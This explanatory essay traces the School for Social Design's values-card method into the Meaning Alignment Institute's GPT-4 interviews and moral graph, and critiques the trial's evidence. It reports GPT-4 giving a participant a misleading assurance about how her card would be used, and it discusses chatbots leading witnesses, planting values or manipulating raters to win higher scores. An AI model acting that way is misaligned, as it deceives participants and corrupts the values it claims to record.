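Value sensitive design, which researchers developed in the 1990s, was an established method for working with values long before the school opened. It combines conceptual, technical and empirical investigations, according to *About VSD*, a page on the tradition's website. Its practitioners consider both the people who use a technology and those it affects indirectly. They also distinguish between the designer's values, the values the technology explicitly supports, and the values of the people it affects.

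Value sensitive design and the School for Social Design define values differently. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) quotes Batya Friedman, a founder of value sensitive design, who defines values as guiding principles that people see as "broadly desirable, worthwhile, important, or good in life". The School's textbook defines them as what people attend to "when they make their most meaningful choices". Edelman's definition gives a designer more detail about the experience to make possible. Friedman's covers things that people consider important but rarely find meaningful. For instance, a borrower may care about privacy without ever having made a meaningful choice about it, so a loan app designed only from values cards could neglect it.

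Value sensitive design also has a longer public record of use. People have used its Envisioning Cards, a set of prompts for designers, to explore how phones could keep homeless young people safe in the United States and to plan national health care systems in East Africa. This use doesn't prove benefit either. Wong notes that researchers often evaluate tools for values and ethics in laboratories or classrooms, where they test usability. The school has published even less evaluation of its own method.

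### Designers who lack the power to change the product

Wong makes a more basic objection, that such tools tend to assume individual designers can change what their company makes. He gives the example of Francine, a user experience worker at a large software company, whom he interviewed in 2018. She and her colleagues learned that a client was involved in harming migrant families and had asked for help with its software. Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter of objection. Her manager seemed supportive, but a senior executive replied, in effect, "do your job". The company then hired an outside contractor to help the client.

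Francine had already identified the problem and spoken up, so a better way of describing her values would not have changed the outcome. Wong suggests working on the conditions around designers, such as company review processes, communities of people who raise ethical concerns, and law and policy.

The objection applies to much of Edelman's method. The host of a retreat can send the funders home after a day, but a designer at Twitter can't remove advertising even if it crowds out deep work. The School for Social Design was aware of the problem. It taught students to argue for their chosen values within a team, and its draft course plan, *Project Based Redesign*, includes the question of how well placed a student is to make changes or win support for them. That question might help the school choose students with some influence, but it wouldn't give the others any.

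Edelman makes a similar concession about whole markets in *Practical Techniques*. He says that even if many designers made good spaces, those who make funnels and tubes would still be more successful at large scale. He blames an arrangement he calls "piling up strangers", in which one professional serves a queue of customers who don't know each other. For example, Margaret, who used to cook for two friends, opens a restaurant. She no longer has time to make anyone a special dish from their childhood, so she serves pizza, which nearly everyone likes. Recommender systems add to the problem because they learn mostly from what people click on when they are alone.

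He also told Clearer Thinking that markets serve individuals better than groups. Finding a flat for one person is easy, but renting a house with friends takes a lot of coordination. Designers would face the pressures Edelman describes even if they owned the company, whereas Wong's designers are held back by their managers.

### An app store that rates meaning

Edelman's proposed remedy starts with phone app stores. Each store would keep a database of at least a few hundred sources of meaning that people commonly lack. For each user, it would record which sources were missing, whether the user had friends to share them with, where a new space might fit into the user's life, and which hard steps stood in the way.

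In Edelman's example, the store recommends an app called Matter because he wants an intellectual community. Later it asks whether he is finding companions who share his interests and research questions he is deeply curious about. These questions come from the middle of his values card. Apple would use the answers to rank Matter, and a report card would show users how well the store's recommendations had worked for them. They could compare Apple's recommender with Facebook's. Edelman hopes this would pressure both app makers and stores, and that insurers might reward recommenders that keep people healthy and fulfilled.

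The proposal answers part of Wong's objection, since a designer could point to a ranking that managers already cared about. But it also recreates the problem of Edelman's bars. Once an app's income depends on whether users report finding companions, its makers have a reason to coax users into saying they have. Specific questions make this harder than a general satisfaction score would, but the answers are still self-reports. Edelman expects software to eventually guess people's values, ask them only to confirm, and look for evidence in their messages. That would reduce the reliance on surveys but would also considerably reduce privacy.

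Apple and Google would also have to adopt a system that could make their own stores look bad. Edelman says he has no plan to make this happen and thinks it would take "a vast cultural shift".

The new store would still pile up strangers, so Edelman also proposes "space trains", in which work passes through a series of groups that improve it and label what is good about it, much as a scientific paper passes from co-authors to advisers, reviewers and readers. In his version of TikTok, members of a group comment on each other's drafts, and the best videos reach other groups through the labels members give them. Payment is difficult because so many people contribute to each video. Edelman guesses that records of who took part could help divide the money, but he calls the details an open question.

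## How the interview became a chatbot

Edelman's app store would require information about the values of millions of people, far more than trained interviewers could reach. By early 2023 he was using a language model to do part of the work. He and Ellie Hain, an artist and cultural strategist, had just launched Rebuilding Meaning, a project for reorganising society around what people find meaningful. Hain set out its social vision in a talk, and Edelman presented the practical plan in a free talk on the school's methods.

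In the talk, Hain proposed a language model that would help people work out what they find meaningful. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 080*, Rutt objected that such models compile what the crowd thinks. Edelman replied that the task was closer to translation, because the model turns a person's long story into attentional policies that would also fit other stories. Edelman already had a version that worked from a few examples, which he found surprisingly good but not ready for general use. As he described it, the model replaced the listeners who sorted the interviewee's words in the school's team game, but not the person who asked the questions.

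On 28 August 2023 Edelman advertised the last places on a course about measuring meaning to "tune models and build systems to support it". The next day he announced a new name, the Institute for Meaning Alignment, which later became the Meaning Alignment Institute. He and Oliver Klingefjord also published a plan for "democratic fine-tuning". Under the plan, a chatbot would interview the public about their values, and developers would train a model on the results.

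Aligning a language model means training it so that its answers follow a chosen standard, such as the user's instructions, a company's rules or a set of human values. Interviewing the public is a way to keep a few employees at an AI company from choosing that standard for everyone. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, Edelman and Klingefjord also feared that obedient models would replace soldiers and fund managers, who sometimes refuse bad orders.

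OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid for the first trial. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) confirms that the project was one of ten chosen from nearly 1,000 applications to receive $100,000 grants. OpenAI's participant list for the programme's demonstration day gives the School for Social Design as one of Edelman's affiliations.

### The GPT-4 interview

Klingefjord, Edelman and Ryan Lowe, who was an OpenAI researcher for most of the project, described the interview in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. The interviewer was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, following written instructions. Participants chose one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he sits at his computer instead of doing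 his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Participants then said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. GPT-4 had four ways to get from this answer to a value. It usually began by asking what the person pays attention to when they make a choice based on the value. If they gave a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule was meant to enable. It could also ask about a time when they had lived by the value. If they couldn't think of one, it could ask about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to.

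Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* gives an example of the second strategy. A participant proposes a rule that ChatGPT should send the girl to her local religious leader. The participant's underlying reason may be that the girl should have wise people in her life who know her and can advise her well.

Once GPT-4 had a set of policies, it was instructed to check that they were constitutive, meaning part of living well for this person. A second prompt turned the policies into a values card, and the participant could ask for changes until they were satisfied. Some participants never saw the card GPT-4 had written for them because the software judged that an earlier participant's card recorded the same value. It showed them the earlier card instead and asked how well it represented what they cared about.

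### A conversation that began with a slogan

One participant's opening message on the abortion scenario was "Do what Jesus would want you to do. Don't do it." She added that abortion was murder. A separate prompt was used to rate all the opening messages for ideology, and hers scored highest. When GPT-4 asked for a personal story, she quoted the commandment against killing. It then asked about a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her. She recalled thinking she was pregnant in college, when she would have had an abortion because she was "more concerned about" herself.

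GPT-4 asked what she notices when she looks back, and she wrote that her faith had matured. In her next answer, she said she thinks about how others would feel, and remembered how scared she had been and how little she had considered the outcome. These were her most personal answers, and an interviewer from the school could have used her fear or regret to ask which way of living she had neglected. GPT-4 instead asked whether these things opened up new possibilities. She said they would if she remembered to look to the Bible. GPT-4 asked whether the Bible made her more confident, and she agreed.

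The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", told ChatGPT to attend to four things:

- situations where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions
- feelings of loyalty and blessing
- actions that fit the user's beliefs
- the consequences of not adhering to them

She had not mentioned loyalty or blessing, and the card left out her concern for how others would feel. "Actions that align with the user's religious beliefs" is also hardly more specific than "be honest", Edelman's own example of a policy that is too vague.

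She approved the card on the condition that ChatGPT use it only with Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 assured her that the card was personal and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. This was misleading, since the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted one model that would suit people of all political groups and cultures. She then rejected the card. GPT-4 repeated its assurance, and she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians." GPT-4 then thanked her for submitting her value, but the transcript contains no revised card.

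Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman count this conversation as a success because it moved from a slogan to her constitutive policies. It did lead her to talk about her own life, which a survey on abortion would not have done. But the card would probably fail the school's first check, which is whether the middle of the card matches what the person attends to. One transcript isn't enough to establish how common such failures were, though this is the one they chose to print in full.

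### What the chatbot kept and what it dropped

| | The school's interview | The GPT-4 interview |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The person's own emotion, meaningful moment or project | How ChatGPT should answer someone else's question |
| Shared questions | What the person attends to, other times in their life, people they admire | The same |
| Time | About an hour per value for beginners, perhaps ten minutes with practice | A median of 15 minutes, including judging other people's values |
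| Main test | Would the person still live this way if any one benefit disappeared? | An instruction to check that the policies are not merely instrumental |
| Card | Title, what the person attends to, how "life gets" as a result | Title, an instruction to ChatGPT, what to attend to |

The new starting point makes the interview harder. Asking how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion invites opinions about how other people should behave, which the school taught its students to set aside, so GPT-4 has to lead the participant back to their own life. The interview also collects human values for a machine to use. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman acknowledge that the values an AI should have may differ from human ones, since the ideal role for an AI in therapy may not be that of a human therapist.

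The new card omits the reasons that used to appear at the bottom, so readers can no longer use them to tell a value from a goal. GPT-4 also has to word the card for strangers, whereas a student could call one "love my turtle" because only the student and perhaps a designer had to understand it. The Meaning Alignment Institute hoped GPT-4's wording would help people with different ideologies embrace the same card.

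This goal affects what the interview can record. The Meaning Alignment Institute does not count "white supremacy" or "making the suckers pay" as values, so the chatbot looks for a more relatable motive, such as "protecting my community", that the person will accept as their own. In a footnote, the institute concedes that some rules have no underlying value, and says the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the user. A student at the school could discard a sentence that failed the value check, but the chatbot was supposed to end the interview with a card.

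The origin of the main ideas is well documented. The Meaning Alignment Institute refers readers to Edelman's talk and the textbook's chapter on values cards for more on its method, and cites the chapter on crowding out for the difference between sources of meaning and ideological commitments. The origin of the individual questions is less certain. Asking about admired people closely resembles one of the school's follow-ups, but *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* doesn't say where the four strategies came from and doesn't cite the textbook. Asking for personal stories is common among interviewers, so a similarity there would prove little by itself.

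### From cards to a moral graph

The cards become the points of a moral graph, and participants' judgements become the links. GPT-4 picks two related cards and writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other. In one story, a person who relied on discipline gets absorbed in astronomy after talking to a friend, and concludes that curiosity is a better route to achievement. Participants say whether the person became wiser, meaning that someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one in that context, because the new value clarifies what mattered or balances it with other concerns. If enough participants agree, the graph gets a link from discipline to curiosity for situations where motivation is the problem. PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, then finds the highest-ranked values in each context.

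The trial recruited 500 people through Prolific, a site that pays participants in studies. The sample represented the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman report that 97% reached a values card and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. After the software merged matching cards, the graph had 85 values and 100 links. People whose opening messages sounded ideological felt just as well represented as the others.

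The Meaning Alignment Institute's first report, from October 2023, gives a different count. It says 71 possible links had enough votes to be considered, and two of them were eliminated because of disagreement about their direction. Neither account explains how the number of links later reached 100.

### What the participants' approval can show

These figures show that ordinary people can finish the interview quickly and usually like the result, but not that the cards are accurate, because people may endorse a flattering card that is wrong. The 97% figure is ambiguous, since an interviewer that nearly always produces a card may produce one even for people who have only stated a rule.

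Two other results leave the same doubt. Among participants who received a merged card, 95% felt it represented them well. This may mean that the software matched people's values accurately, or that people readily accept a well-written card. When participants judged which cards were wise to apply to their scenario, they chose cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time and cards from their own 38.2% of the time. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations, but cards vague enough to sound wise anywhere would give the same result. Counting how many deliberately mismatched cards people reject would help separate these explanations.

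Two comparison groups of 300 people in the study also used Pol.is, a website where participants vote on each other's statements. The chatbot process scored higher on every legitimacy question the paper compares. However, its participants also talked privately with an attentive interviewer, which they may have enjoyed regardless of the kind of card it produced. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *New paper on aligning AI with human values* asked what happened to the results when the team varied the process. The paper reports no trial with a different interviewer or card format.

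GPT-4 also wrote the stories that participants used to compare values. In the discipline story, the narrator is exhausted and uninspired until curiosity takes over, so a reader has little reason to side with discipline. A fairer test would also include a story about someone whose curiosity never led to finished work until they learned discipline.

After the study, participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% agreed that theirs was in a fair position on the graph. An appendix to the paper describes the same result as 89% of people with a "less wise" value endorsing the winner ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because a person can think the voting was fair and still prefer their own value.

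Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman anticipated some of these problems. They write that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest replacing GPT-4's stories with real ones from participants' conversations. They also acknowledge that an American sample can't show whether the method works in Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates, and that they don't know whether users would prefer a model trained on the graph. Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute had warned that the chatbot might "lead the witness" or plant false values that served whoever ran the system. The institute's *Our Tech* responds that the chatbot double-checks that it isn't doing this. But GPT-4 is then checking its own work, and the only other check is the participant's approval.

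The commenter on LessWrong also questioned the claim that attentional policies are less prone to over-optimisation because they are closer to what people care about. If developers trained a model hard enough to earn high ratings on a value, the model would still have an incentive to manipulate the people giving the ratings, just as Edelman's bar owners had an incentive to manufacture smiles. The commenter thought the system was safer mainly because it used the cards to prompt a model already grounded in ordinary human writing, which puts less optimisation pressure on the ratings.

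### After the 2023 trial

The next step was to train a model. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord raised $5,550 to fine-tune an open-source model, starting with synthetic data. He and his co-authors said in their 2024 paper that they were training a model on a larger graph.

In *AI and My Values*, a different research group (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) has since compared a chatbot's estimate of people's values with an independent measure. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, exchanging an average of about 159 messages each. An AI then extracted topics and values from the conversations, answered questions as it predicted each participant would, and explained its reasoning. Participants judged the results in two-hour interviews. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

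The AI also predicted participants' answers to psychologist Shalom Schwartz's standard questionnaire on 19 values. Its predictions agreed moderately with their actual answers, but it systematically rated self-direction too high and tradition too low. Some participants liked seeing themselves from outside, but they objected when the AI made too much of a passing remark, missed a cultural nuance or fell back on a stereotype. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding to deceive or misdirect people.

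The study shows that a chatbot can convince most of its users while making consistent errors, a possibility the 500-person trial left open. However, the study did not test Edelman's interview, and Schwartz defines values differently, as goals that guide people across situations. The bias against tradition would be especially worrying in an interviewer for the moral graph. In the graph's religious branch, the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises personal conscience. Participants may have found it wiser than "Religious Adherence", but GPT-4 wrote both cards and the stories connecting them.

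All the published figures from the 2023 trial come from interviews conducted by GPT-4, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the trial with a newer model. A current model might handle the objection to "Religious Adherence" better. It might also write more persuasive cards, so a higher approval rate would not show that the cards were more accurate.

The institute has meanwhile applied its notion of values more widely through its full-stack alignment programme, announced in July 2025, which aims to align both AI systems and the institutions that use them with what people value. In *EP 325 Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, Rutt lists attentional policies among the topics he discussed with Edelman, along with the failure of markets and voting to capture what people care about. The programme calls for "thick models of value", which hold more information than a ranking of preferences.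 One project is a "super negotiator" for contracts. In principle, a negotiator given information about what its clients want to be able to attend to could look for arrangements neither side had thought to request.

Some of this work returns to product design, the school's original subject. In August 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute sought testers for a social app, which it planned to use for research on AI as a market intermediary. In February 2026 Klingefjord wrote about the new constitution for Claude, in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its model should behave.

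The school may no longer be teaching. In late 2025, the latest post in Edelman's school newsletter was still the course notice of August 2023. The newsletter's list of posts includes no announcement of a closure.
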